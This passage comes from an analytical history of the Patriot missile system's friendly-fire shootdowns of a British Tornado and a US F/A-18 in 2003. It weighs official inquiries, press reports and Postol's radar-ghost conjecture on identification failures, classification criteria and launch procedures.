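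One of the failures in the trials occurred when IFF interrogations overloaded transponders. A transponder needs a moment to answer each interrogation, so it cannot answer them all if many radars interrogate it at once. The problem should get worse as a force grows, because more batteries, ships and aircraft send interrogations. In 2003 the coalition had about 50 Patriot batteries, according to the Los Angeles Times, and UPI reported more than 1,000 aircraft over Iraq each day.

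The center also called communications "a choke point" and wrote that not every unit had continuous access to the air picture on the data link. A battery could therefore get no answer to an IFF query because the transponder was busy and, without the data link, not learn that another unit had already identified the aircraft.

Patriot's IFF processor sits at the base of the radar panel, and UPI reported that crews had a history of accidentally kicking and damaging it. An Army maintenance flier warned soldiers to keep their feet away. Under the 1987 design, a battery with no working IFF equipment skipped the final check and launched.

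### How the evidence divides among the three faults

| Evidence | Made public by | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Green Flag, 1988 | UPI, from Chlebowski | IFF |
| Joint test, August 1993 | UPI, from the National Research Council | Coordination and shared air picture |
| Coyle's report, 1995 | Government Executive | Shared air picture |
| Unnamed Pentagon report, 1996 | CBS News | Not stated |
| Exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002 | CBS News; Boese for 2000 and 2002 | Not stated |
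| Patriot operational tests, undated | Hawley | Classification |
| Trials in Southwest Asia, undated | Government Executive, from the Army briefing | IFF and shared air picture |

The evidence is strongest on IFF. Green Flag and the Southwest Asia trials both indicated that it was weak, Green Flag supplied percentages, and the Army acknowledged the weakness in its own briefing. A Defense Science Board task force examined Mode 4's performance again after the war. Coyle's office and the Army also provided good evidence that the services shared the air picture badly, but no measurements.

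There is much less evidence of wrong classification. It consists mainly of Hawley's sentence, in which "misclassification" could mean that Patriot displayed aircraft as missiles, missiles as aircraft, or one kind of missile as another. Hawley then criticized the Army for letting crews believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with anti-radiation or ballistic missiles. This strongly suggests that the tests had shown such confusion, but he did not report it as a test result.

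These accounts show that Patriot "shot down" friendly aircraft in exercises and misclassified tracks in operational tests, but they do not show that the misclassified tracks were the friendly aircraft in the simulated shootdowns. None describes a test in which Patriot misclassified an aircraft as a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Misclassification as an anti-radiation missile led to the loss of the Tornado.

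In April 2003, Coyle also suggested a possible cause without mentioning a test that had demonstrated it, though he may not have been free to discuss classified results. He told the Los Angeles Times that Patriot should have been able to distinguish relatively slow aircraft from fast rockets, and that if it could not, crews needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". He told Boese that the radar was excellent, but that it was less clear whether the software used its information properly. A Pentagon official familiar with the program told UPI that a ballistic warhead "looks entirely different than a fighter jet".

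The faults are also more dangerous together than separately. In a made-up example, IFF fails on one friendly flight in 20 and Patriot wrongly classifies one in 1,000 as a missile. If the errors are independent, both affect one flight in 20,000. An exercise with a few hundred flights would almost certainly miss the combination, but an air force flying 1,000 sorties a day past Patriot batteries would see it about every 20 days. In the real system the errors were not independent, because Patriot treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a missile. Tests that measured each fault separately would therefore have understated the risk of both happening at once.

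### What remains classified

Hawley wrote in 2007 that the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot's performance in the war was classified, as were the board of inquiry reports from which he took some of his quotations. Grosvenor left the detailed Green Flag results out of his 1991 paper because they were classified. The military's statements about the 2000 and 2002 exercises are a few words each.

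The public accounts of the tests omit the type and flight path of each misclassified aircraft, the symbol that appeared on the screen, the software and classification criteria in use, and whether the transponder was working. These details would show whether, before the shootdowns, the Army had recorded a case of a friendly jet descending toward a battery and appearing on the battery's screen as an anti-radiation missile.

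## The Tornado, 23 March 2003

A Patriot crew shot down the Tornado after the system displayed it as an anti-radiation missile. No published test result from before the war describes this mistake. The fullest public account of the shootdown is the summary that the Ministry of Defence issued in May 2004, after a year-long Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The board had the wreckage, the jet's accident data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, and it shared information with the US Army's investigators.

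### The flight home

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait, with a larger group of coalition aircraft. Kevin Main was the pilot and David Williams the navigator. They had attacked targets in south-west Baghdad, according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006), which reported evidence from their inquest.

Before the engines started, ground crew tested the jet's Mode 4 transponder and found it working. A British unit with Rapier air defense missiles, which regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, did not log a fault. Back over Kuwait, the crew noted during their checks that the IFF switches were set correctly, and they had no sign that anything was wrong. The board later found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to any interrogation during the mission.

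The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles and had up to 50 tracks to monitor, according to Flight International (2004). As the Tornado began its descent, the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew launched a missile, which hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 meters) and killed both men aboard before either could start to eject.

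The official summary gives an exact time only for the hit, which was at 2348 Greenwich Mean Time on 22 March, or 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait. The summary's cover therefore carries the earlier date, and the notice of the deaths in the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* places them on Saturday 22 March. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a CNAS report that discusses the case at length, gives 24 March, which is wrong in either time zone.

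The position of the battery is less certain. BBC News reported that the jet was hit 16 miles from its base, and Flight International wrote that the battery engaged it at a range of 25 kilometers. Sixteen miles is just under 26 kilometers, so the battery may have been near the base, or one figure may be a garbled version of the other. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the shootdown, places the battery at Camp Doha. The official summary mentions Camp Doha only as the headquarters of the land forces commander.

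If the jet had flown straight in from 16 miles out at that height, it would have descended at an average of about 12 degrees, roughly four times as steep as an airliner's usual approach. That would help explain why a computer might mistake it for something diving at the radar.

### What counted as an anti-radiation missile

According to McCarthy, Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad because the Army places Patriot batteries in many countries, where crews may face many different missiles. Crews can use a single worldwide set of criteria anywhere without adjustment, but it fits no particular theater well.

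A senior RAF source told Flight International that Patriot's targeting was so generic that "many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria". An article on the lessons of the case in The Cove, an Australian Army website, asked how a system that analyses speed, range, altitude and angle of descent could mistake one jet of a pair for a missile.

The details of the criteria are not in the public record, but a made-up example shows how they could match an aircraft. Suppose one type of missile arrives at 700 meters per second and a shallow angle of 10 degrees, and another at 250 meters per second and a steep 40 degrees. Criteria that accept all speeds and angles between those values will also accept a jet descending at 250 meters per second and 12 degrees, although neither missile flies like that. Adding more missile types can widen the ranges further.

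If the tighter, Iraq-specific criteria the board wanted had excluded a jet on a normal approach, the Tornado would have stayed on the screen as an aircraft. It would still have given no IFF reply, but the self-defense rule for anti-radiation missiles would not have applied.

### The self-defense rule

The battery's primary job was to protect ground troops from missile attack, so its right to fire at the Tornado depended on the self-defense rule for anti-radiation missiles. Hawley calls the firing "a permissible self-defense engagement". The published accounts paraphrase the rule rather than quote it.

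All the information that triggered the rule came from the battery's own equipment. The computer classified the Tornado as a missile, the radar showed it flying toward the battery, and the interrogator received no reply. The Cove reports that the battery was under weapons tight, which gives an unknown aircraft some protection. But a missile flying at a coalition radar can only be hostile, so the missile symbol also marked the Tornado as an enemy, and there was no separate identification step.

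The British board found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough. In a written statement to Parliament, the junior defense minister Caplin (2004) said they could not prevent a friendly aircraft without working IFF from "being classified as an anti-radiation missile". No rule could have prevented that, because the computer classified the aircraft before any rule applied. But a rule could have required the crew to check further before acting on the symbol, such as by repeating the IFF question a few seconds later, watching whether the track leveled off, or calling the neighboring battery on the radio.

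Each of these would have taken time, and against a real missile the delay might have led to the loss of the radar and the people near it. The Cove suggests a narrower change, tightening the rules or the weapons control status for a battery that is cut off from the wider air picture. That would have prevented this crew from firing in self-defense, or made it harder, while still allowing it for batteries that could check what they saw.

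### The crew fired the missile

Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Units put their launchers on standby after the first. Neither point establishes that the computer launched the missile that hit ZG710.

The evidence suggests that the system was not in automatic mode. The official summary says that the crew had to decide whether to engage and that they launched the missile. It also says that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had delayed firing. That makes little sense for automatic mode, in which a crew's delay does not stop the missile from launching. US Central Command, which ran the war, also said that the crew fired.

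Only Scharre explicitly says that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode. He writes that each engagement needed human approval, and that the operator accepted the classification and authorized the shot. He wrote this 13 years later and gives no source for the mode, but it fits the official account.

The two accounts can be reconciled. Batteries could run in automatic mode for ballistic missiles alone, as those involved in the F/A-18 shootdown did. The battery that shot down the Tornado may have had the same setting and still needed an operator's authorization to engage anything else, including an anti-radiation missile. This is an inference, since the official summary does not discuss modes, but the conclusion that a person authorized the launch does not depend on it.

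### Ten seconds, one minute or three minutes

Published figures for the time involved differ widely:

| Account | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | About one minute | The crew's time to decide whether to engage |
| Flight International | Less than one minute | The crew's time to decide whether to engage |
| Hawley (2007) | Less than 10 seconds | The "engagement decision time line" |
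| The Cove | Three minutes | From classification to the destruction of the jet |

The three minutes are hard to reconcile with the official summary, which says that the jet met the criteria as it started its descent and that the pilot had "just begun" that descent when the missile struck. The Cove gives no source for the figure.

The discrepancy between Hawley and the board matters more because both had access to good evidence. Hawley's team read documents from the official inquiries, including classified ones. But he gives the figure in passing, as an example of how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, and the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. He may have meant the time the crew took between first looking at the symbol and launching, rather than the time they had available.

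Another possibility is that the crew believed they had much less time to decide than the jet actually allowed. At an assumed speed of 250 meters per second, an aircraft flying at the battery from 25 kilometers away arrives in 100 seconds. If the Patriot missile needs 25 of those seconds, the crew have 75 seconds to decide, which is close to the board's figure of one minute. A missile of the kind the crew believed they were facing, assumed to be three times as fast, would arrive in 33 seconds and leave them about eight.

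The board's figure is more reliable because it comes from a formal inquiry into this event and it is clear what it measures. If the crew had less than ten seconds, even an excellent crew could have done little except trust the symbol, and the remedies would have to be changes to the criteria and the rules. A minute gave the crew time to repeat the IFF interrogation and see whether the track changed.

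### What the crew had learned to do

The board called the crew "fully trained". Flight International (2004), in its first report on the findings that May, called them "newly trained". Both may be right, since a crew can complete the Army's course and still have little experience.

Like Hawley, the board described an emphasis on reacting quickly and trusting the system. It also found that the Army had taught crews to recognize generic threats and had not concentrated on the threats specific to Iraq or on how to spot a false alarm. Reacting quickly ruled out the easiest way to avoid the mistake, which was to wait. The Tornado would eventually have leveled off or turned toward the runway, and the symbol would probably have changed with its path.

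Training on false alarms might therefore have prevented the shootdown, if it taught the crew what to look for. A crew that had practiced on jets wrongly displayed as missiles could have compared the track's speed with that of a real missile, looked for a second aircraft flying the same route, or waited 20 seconds to see whether the object leveled off. Telling crews to be careful would have helped less. According to The Cove, the tactical control officer, who had the authority to fire, had no other information to check the system's recommendation against.

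Turnover made this worse. The Cove cites Army Research Laboratory work that found "personnel turbulence" in Patriot crews to be a contributing factor and traced much of it to the normal workings of the Army's personnel system. Crews need several years to become expert, and soldiers changed posts before then.

### A battery with one source of identification

The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its only link to battalion was a voice relay through a neighboring battery. The board thought that with more information the crew would have been more likely to recognize ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The Cove adds that the other Tornado in the pair had a working transponder. A crew that knew two friendly jets were due back together, and could see one identified as a friend, would have had a strong reason to doubt that the other was a missile.

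A data link could thus have prevented the shootdown. The voice relay might have done so too, but the crew would have had to call the neighboring battery, wait for it to ask battalion, and get the answer, all within a minute. The Army could also have kept the battery out of action until its equipment arrived, but the troops it protected would then have had less cover against ballistic missiles.

McCarthy points out that without the Mode 1 codes, the battery could identify aircraft only by Mode 4. The Tornado did not respond in Mode 4. The board concluded that the lack of Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely.

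The missing Mode 1 codes may be the weakest of the board's factors. Loading them would have helped only if the fault had affected Mode 4 alone. If the probable power failure disabled the whole transponder, the jet could not have answered a Mode 1 interrogation either. The published summary does not state which happened.

### The transponder

The board was much surer about Mode 4, since a valid reply in that mode would have broken the chain at its first link.

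The RAF missed two chances to catch the fault. No procedure required a controller to check after takeoff that the jet responded to identification queries, and the cockpit warning did not cover every type of power failure. The board ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched off the identification equipment, by accident or on purpose.

The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, recommended a challenge-and-response check after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. According to The Cove, the checks changed almost immediately, in 2003. Flight International reported that the RAF would finish fitting a newer IFF system to its first 40 GR4 Tornados in 2004 and to the whole GR4 fleet by mid-2007.

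The transponder also explains much of the delay in the inquiry. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee noted in 2007 that boards of inquiry were supposed to finish within 14 weeks. This one took 12 months, partly because it waited for the defense research company QinetiQ to study the IFF system. It also had trouble getting technical data from the United States in a format that British systems could use.

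Scharre describes the shootdown as the failure of three "separate, independent systems": automated target recognition, IFF, and the operator. He argues that one or even two failures would have been manageable. But the three were closely connected, because the missing IFF reply counted toward the computer's classification and could then seem to confirm it to the operator. A broken power supply in one jet, together with very broad classification criteria, could defeat all three safeguards.

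### The route and the instructions

ZG710 flew home at the published speeds and heights. The board found that those procedures did not take into account where the Patriot batteries stood or which areas their missiles covered. If they had, the jet might have taken a different route. On a route that did not descend toward a battery, the jet would not have looked like a missile aimed at the battery's radar, even with its transponder dead and the Patriot software unchanged.

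The command structure may help explain the oversight. The air operations center coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defense, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's ground-based air defense. Liaison officers connected the two. The board found "a breakdown in planning and communication" and recommended closer coordination between the planners and the people running operations, but the summary does not specify where the breakdown occurred.

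Aircraft that lost their IFF had a procedure to follow, but the Tornado's crew did not know they had lost it. The board also found that the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading. Clearer instructions alone would not have saved the crew, because they did not know they needed them. Even with a cockpit warning, seemingly the simplest remedy, the crew might have followed the misleading instructions and handled the fault wrongly, so both the lack of a warning and the instructions would have needed fixing.

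### Three official answers

On 14 May 2004 the British government published the board's summary, and US Central Command announced the result of its own investigation. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command blamed a failure of the aircraft's transponder for the misidentification. It concluded that the Patriot crew had fired "in perceived self-defense", following existing procedures and rules. It found no negligence, and no one faced charges or discipline.

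The board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it listed those rules among eight contributory factors. Five of the eight concerned Patriot: the criteria, the rules, the doctrine and training, the lack of links, and the IFF procedures. Central Command's announcement, as the press service reported it, named only the fault on the British side.

The British had little power over those five. In its published recommendations, the board proposed that the RAF study its own transponders and plan its airspace better. It also asked that the US investigators receive the full British report and that British liaison officers at Central Command follow up on what the Americans did. The board thought the existing criteria were far too broad, but none of its published recommendations called for narrower ones.

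The inquest took place in Oxford on 30 and 31 October 2006. The coroner, Andrew Walker, called the deaths "entirely avoidable". According to the Irish Examiner's *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'*, he blamed a series of "glaring failures" that led the battery to label the jet as an anti-radiation missile. BBC News reported that he criticized placing an autonomous battery so close to a busy flight path and said its crew had been inadequately trained.

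The coroner and the board described the same conflict between the route and the battery. The coroner faulted the battery's position, and the board faulted procedures that did not account for it. They disagreed less about training than their wording suggests. The board's summary called the crew "fully trained" because they had completed the Army's training, but the board also criticized what that training contained.

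Walker recorded a narrative verdict, in which a coroner describes how someone died without choosing a standard category. A list of Iraq inquests deposited with the UK Parliament shows that he had reached a harsher verdict a month earlier, finding that two British soldiers who died in Iraq on 23 March 2003 were unlawfully killed.

Flight International reported that the Ministry of Defence spoke of "unique circumstances". The combination may have been unique, but *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, notes that operators and pilots already knew about most of Patriot's problems with IFF. Pilots feared flying near the batteries because the radars locked on to their aircraft so often. The study also points out that the false tracks described in accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown played no part in the loss of the Tornado. In the Tornado's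 case, the radar was tracking a real object and the computer misidentified it.

### Whether any such missile existed

All the real enemy targets in Hawley's count of US Patriot engagements were ballistic missiles, so no American battery engaged a real anti-radiation missile. Iraq could have fired one that no battery shot at, but the published findings don't mention one.

It is harder to say whether Iraq had any anti-radiation missiles it could use. The board referred to "the known threat from Iraq" without listing what that threat included. Most anti-radiation missiles are launched from aircraft, and an unnamed defense analyst in London told Guilbaud (2003), a reporter for the French news agency AFP, that Iraqi aircraft posed no threat to allied forces. The analyst added that an American radar aircraft would have detected any suspect plane before the Patriot battery did. The Cove, however,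 describes Iraq's ability to use manned aircraft against the coalition as unknown at the time.

How far a crew could rely on the symbol depended heavily on how many anti-radiation missiles Iraq fired. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the war. If the criteria had misclassified even one sortie in 10,000 as an anti-radiation missile, about four friendly aircraft would have appeared as missiles. If Iraq had also fired four real ones, and the system had recognized them all, the symbol would have been right half the time. If Iraq fired none, every such symbol in the war was false, however good the radar and software were. Narrower criteria would only have reduced the number of false symbols.

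Commanders could have worked this out before the war from intelligence about Iraq's air force and its weapons. The crew in the van had little information, and their recent experience was misleading. According to Flight International, their battery had engaged a real Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. That gave them reason to believe the system when it reported a ballistic missile, but it was not evidence that the other symbol was reliable.

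## The F-16 incident and the F/A-18, 24 March to 2 April 2003

For weeks before the invasion, other Patriot crews in Kuwait had seen false ballistic missiles on their consoles, and no one had found out why. These crews had less reason to trust their screens than the crew that shot down the Tornado.

### Ballistic missiles that were not there

Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, spent part of early 2003 with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, a Patriot unit from Fort Bliss. According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), soon after his team arrived at Camp Virginia in Kuwait, soldiers in the battalion's operations center were watching the symbol of a ballistic missile approaching from Iraq when a Raytheon employee burst in and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The military's rules for embedded reporters kept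 the team from reporting such problems at the time.

Riggs said the system sometimes displayed a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile, but more often produced a spurious track, a record of an object that was not there. These objects sometimes "didn't exist at all in time and space", he said in remarks reprinted in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), a Military.com post.

A crew has more ways to catch a misclassified aircraft than a spurious track. An aircraft is a real object, with a speed the crew can look up and a transponder that may reply to an IFF query. A spurious track never replies, but crews do not expect a missile to reply either, so they cannot detect the error from the lack of a reply.

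Commanders and soldiers told Riggs that they had never seen anything like the false missiles before Kuwait. One of the battalion's officers wrote daily reports on them, which he said went to higher command. The battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Joe Fischetti, demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. The company's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice telling them from real ones.

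Riggs put the number of false missile tracks in the hundreds. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles during the war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, an article on the official history by the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command. If "hundreds" means 200 and each Iraqi missile appeared once, about one missile symbol in ten was real. The actual share is unknown because several batteries could see the same missile and some of the false tracks appeared before the war. But crews had to doubt each missile symbol and still be ready to act on it within seconds. After a battery shot down the first Iraqi missile over Kuwait on 20 March, a soldier in the control van told Riggs's team that he had at first wondered whether it was real.

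### The battery in Jordan

A Patriot battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the invasion. The Army acknowledged this in an internal briefing on its first lessons from the war, which it posted on the Fort Bliss website by mistake in November 2003. John Pike, of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, found the briefing and republished it before the Army deleted its own copy. According to Riggs, the Army wrote that "this information was not shared with Patriot units" supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The Army thought sharing it could have minimized the problem.

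*Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an information paper by the staff of the U.S. Army's air defense school dated 19 September 2003, reported that information had not flowed between Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan. Like the Jordan battery, other Patriot sites across the region had seen anomalies and had not told one another.

The units in Kuwait already knew that false tracks existed, since Riggs's battalion was reporting them every day. Jordan's experience would have shown them that the fault was not local. Until two days before the invasion, Patriot radars were regularly breaking down in the harsh conditions, and Raytheon sent engineers to repair them. A commander who knew only about his own unit's false tracks could reasonably blame the desert or a bad radar. Learning of the same fault in another country would have given him reason to suspect the software, or the way batteries were operating near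 one another.

Pilots heard even less. Nathan White's father, Dennis, a former Air Force pilot, told Riggs that the Army had not warned the Navy or the Air Force about the danger or how to avoid it. Shortly before his death, Nathan wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries", but he did not know that his jet might appear on their screens as a missile.

### The F-16 near Najaf

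On 24 March, the day after the loss of the Tornado, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* carried Central Command's announcement the next day. The battery's radar had locked on to the jet, and the pilot had responded with a HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one. Fox News' *Centcom*, published the following month, dates the incident to 25 March, probably because Central Command announced it that day.

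The accounts give different reasons for the crew's escape, though they could both be true. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left their radar and launcher on automatic. Government Executive also reported that the crew had left the system running by itself while they sheltered, and that the radar had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. A defense official told the news agency AFP, in a report Dawn published as *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

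The Army said that an operator could override any automatic engagement, but if the crew had left, no one was at the consoles to do so.

It is less clear how close the battery came to firing. In a passage reprinted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003), The Washington Post reported that the battery had "apparently" locked on and prepared to fire. A radar lock shows only that the radar was following the jet. To launch without a crew, the system would also have needed a track that qualified as a target and a launcher ready to fire. The reports describe the launcher as "on automatic" but do not give its status.

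The pilot made an identification error too. StrategyPage wrote that he was looking for Iraqi air defenses when he noticed a ground radar tracking him, and the official who spoke to AFP called the attack a mistake. His American missile was the only anti-radiation missile reported to have been fired at a Patriot radar during the war.

Other pilots had similar encounters without firing. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the airpower analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that more than a few aircrews had dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar), maneuvered hard and called controllers in radar aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock.

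*Patriot = H.A.L.?* counts three attacks on friendly targets in 12 uses of the system, presumably including the F-16. Hawley's count of two in 11 is better because the battery near Najaf did not fire.

### Launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders who wanted an extra check before each launch left Patriot in automatic mode and had batteries move their launchers to standby, according to Hawley. They could have put the system in semi-automatic mode instead.

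In principle, this kept the speed of automatic mode while letting someone examine the track and decide whether to order the launchers back to ready.

But the decision to move a launcher to ready authorized the system to engage any target the computer had already judged to qualify, whereas an operator in semi-automatic mode would have approved one specific track. If two tracks qualified, a commander who had checked only one would have released the system against both.

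The safeguard also depended on whoever ordered a change in the launchers' status remembering that the batteries were in automatic mode. That order could come from battalion, while the mode was a setting in each battery's van.

The crews had little new reason for caution. Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement and described the batteries as "weapons free", by which he meant that a battalion could launch without approval from above. Echo Battery, the unit he was following, first heard that the two dead airmen were to blame for the Tornado shootdown. Soldiers who believed this had less reason to question their own screens.

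### The night of 2 April

Nathan White, 30, was flying one of two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a bombing mission near Karbala. His route passed over the Karbala Gap, a chokepoint on the road to Baghdad. Before the war, intelligence officers had told the 5th Battalion to expect heavy attacks there with chemical warheads, and its crews were on high alert.

Riggs places the shootdown just after midnight on 2 April. The Aviation Safety Network, an accident database that relied on news and other unofficial sources for this entry, gives 00:45 local time on 3 April. The later date is probably right, because it was still 2 April in Washington and in Greenwich Mean Time at that hour, which would explain the official date.

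Central Command published a summary of its investigation in December 2004. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery identified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command post, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected the jet and took it for a missile heading for the battery and the unit it was defending.

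Riggs's sources identified the battery that fired as Echo. Riggs had left by then, but they described to him what the crew saw. The screen showed the symbol for a highly credible ballistic missile, which several batteries were tracking. The computer showed a launch point inside Iraq and an impact point at Echo's own position. The track did not look like any of the false ones the soldiers had seen before, so their experience with false tracks may have made them more confident that this one was real.

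An officer at the battalion command post ordered Echo to bring its launchers up. Two missiles launched, and a few seconds later the screens showed the target destroyed. The crews were euphoric. A missile had sheared off the cockpit of White's jet, and the tail fell into a lake west of Karbala. More than a hundred people joined the search, and they recovered his body on 12 April.

Early reports conflicted on whether American or Iraqi fire had brought him down. Central Command said later in April that it believed a Patriot was responsible.

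Riggs's account of the night needs some caution. His sources are anonymous, and he was less reliable on the Tornado, saying in one place that it appeared on the screen as a cruise missile and in another as a ballistic missile. Much of what his sources told him cannot be checked against recordings, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working. Soldiers had often complained to his team that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce.

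### An order to prepare that launched the missiles

Hawley quotes the order as "Bring your launchers to ready". He writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command post, wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember "in the heat of impending action" that the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The track already qualified as a target, so the first available launcher fired as soon as its status changed to ready.

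The second look never took place. The procedure assumed that a commander would examine the track before releasing the launchers. If Hawley is right, the tactical director released them before he had decided whether to fire, so that he would be ready once he had. With a missile apparently seconds from impact, this was a natural way to save time, and it would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode.

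Riggs's sources described the same mechanism more than a decade before Hawley's account. They said the crew could have pressed a tab for "track amplification data", which would have shown whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The missiles launched before anyone could check.

The Washington Post reported instead that, according to Central Command's summary, the command post "ordered that two missiles be launched", which describes a deliberate decision to fire. Central Command may have summarized an order that resulted in a launch as an order to launch, or the tactical director may have intended more than Hawley believes. Riggs and Hawley's version is more likely because they agree on what the order was about and Hawley had access to people and documents from the investigations. Their version does depend on Hawley's reading of what the director intended.

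Either way, the simplest fix would have been to make readying the launchers and firing them separate acts again. A battery could have switched to semi-automatic mode before moving its launchers to ready, which would have taken a few more seconds. Or the Army could have reserved a word for the order, such as one meaning "release to fire", so that no one could give it as a precaution.

### Why three posts agreed

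Both batteries and the command post believed they were watching a missile. According to Central Command's summary, each report made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The summary does not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for something much faster.

The two batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent observers would have been. Both were using the same kind of radar, the same kind of software and the same classification criteria on the same aircraft, so whatever misled one was likely to mislead the other. The battalion's data link could also pass one unit's judgement to the next, so the second report might partly have repeated the first.

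Other sensors could not easily have corrected them. The Army noted in its information paper that units had failed to receive early warning of ballistic missiles over the data links. It also expected that Patriot would probably be the only system to detect a short-range missile. A crew therefore could not conclude that there was no missile just because no one else had reported one.

### Competing explanations of the track

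The accounts of what the crews were tracking are not all compatible:

| Account | What the track followed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command, 2004 | The F/A-18 | None |
| 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command | Not stated | Electronic interference may have contributed |
| Hawley, 2007 | The F/A-18, misclassified as a ballistic missile | None for this case |
| Hawley, 2017 | Nothing: a false track | Electromagnetic interference with the radar |
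| Postol | A "ghost" of an aircraft | Pulses from a second radar |

According to the Arms Control Association, the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command described "cluttered cyberspace" in its history of the war, with so many electronic devices working close together that their signals confused radars and communications. The command thought this could have contributed to the F/A-18's loss and recommended studying the problem.

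In 2007 Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18, but in 2017 he wrote that interference had created a false track and that the F/A-18 was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". In the later account, the crew fired a PAC-3, and its seeker found the jet while searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist.

For that to happen, the false track must have been close enough to White's jet for the seeker to detect the jet. That would have been a remarkable coincidence if interference had put the track at a random point in the sky, but much less surprising if the jet itself had somehow caused the track.

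### Postol's conjecture

Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who had disputed Patriot's record in 1991, argued in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two Patriot radars lighting up the same aircraft could create a false missile. As his title indicates, this is conjecture. He had no data from the radars involved and estimated the batteries' positions from an Army briefing slide.

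A radar measures distance by sending out a pulse, timing the echo and halving the round trip. Suppose two similar radars, A and B, are in the same operating mode and both send pulses toward a jet. Part of B's pulse bounces off the jet and reaches A. If A cannot distinguish that pulse from its own, it records a second echo, a little later than the first, and registers a second object farther away.

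Postol gives the extra path length as

dL = c dt + dR

where c is the speed of light, dt is how much later B transmits than A, and dR is how much farther the jet is from B than from A. Radar A assumes that the pulse made a round trip, so it places the ghost half that length, dL/2, beyond the jet and in the same direction. In Postol's example the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Light travels 30 kilometers in that time, so the ghost appears 15 kilometers behind the jet.

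The ghost can lose height while the jet flies level. For example, a jet might be flying away from the radar at 250 meters per second, at a height of 9 kilometers. When the jet is 10 kilometers from the radar, the ghost appears on the same line, 25 kilometers away and 22.5 kilometers up. About 30 seconds later, the jet is 15 kilometers away, and the ghost is 30 kilometers away and only 18 kilometers up, having covered some 13 kilometers over the ground. On the radar, it would look like something falling from high altitude at about 450 meters per second, nearly twice the speed of the jet. Postol calculated that at some heights and distances a ghost would match the path of an Al Samoud, one of Iraq's short-range ballistic missiles.

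The conjecture fits several facts. The false tracks were new to crews arriving in Kuwait, where many more Patriot radars were working near one another than at a training range. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists 41 active-duty American batteries and 13 from coalition partners, in eight countries. A high-flying jet would often have been visible to more than one battery's radar. Postol assumed that the radars searched no lower than 3 degrees above the horizon, and at that angle a beam reaches a jet at 30,000 feet from roughly 150 kilometers away.

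A ghost would also help explain the hit, because it lies beyond the real aircraft on the radar's line of sight. A missile flying toward the ghost could pass near the aircraft, and a PAC-3 seeker might then find the aircraft, as Hawley supposed.

Riggs's sources said that the predicted impact point on 2 April was Echo's own position, which means that the track was coming toward the radar. This fits badly with Postol's example. If the delay between the radars is fixed, the ghost's distance from radar A is half the sum of the jet's distance from A, its distance from B, and the distance a radar signal travels during the delay. The ghost can therefore move quickly across the sky, but it cannot approach A faster than the average of the jet's closing speeds on the two radars. For a ghost to close at 1,000 meters per second while the jet closes at 250, the delay would have to shrink by about five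 millionths of a second every second. Two radars with separate clocks might drift that way, but this adds an assumption to Postol's example.

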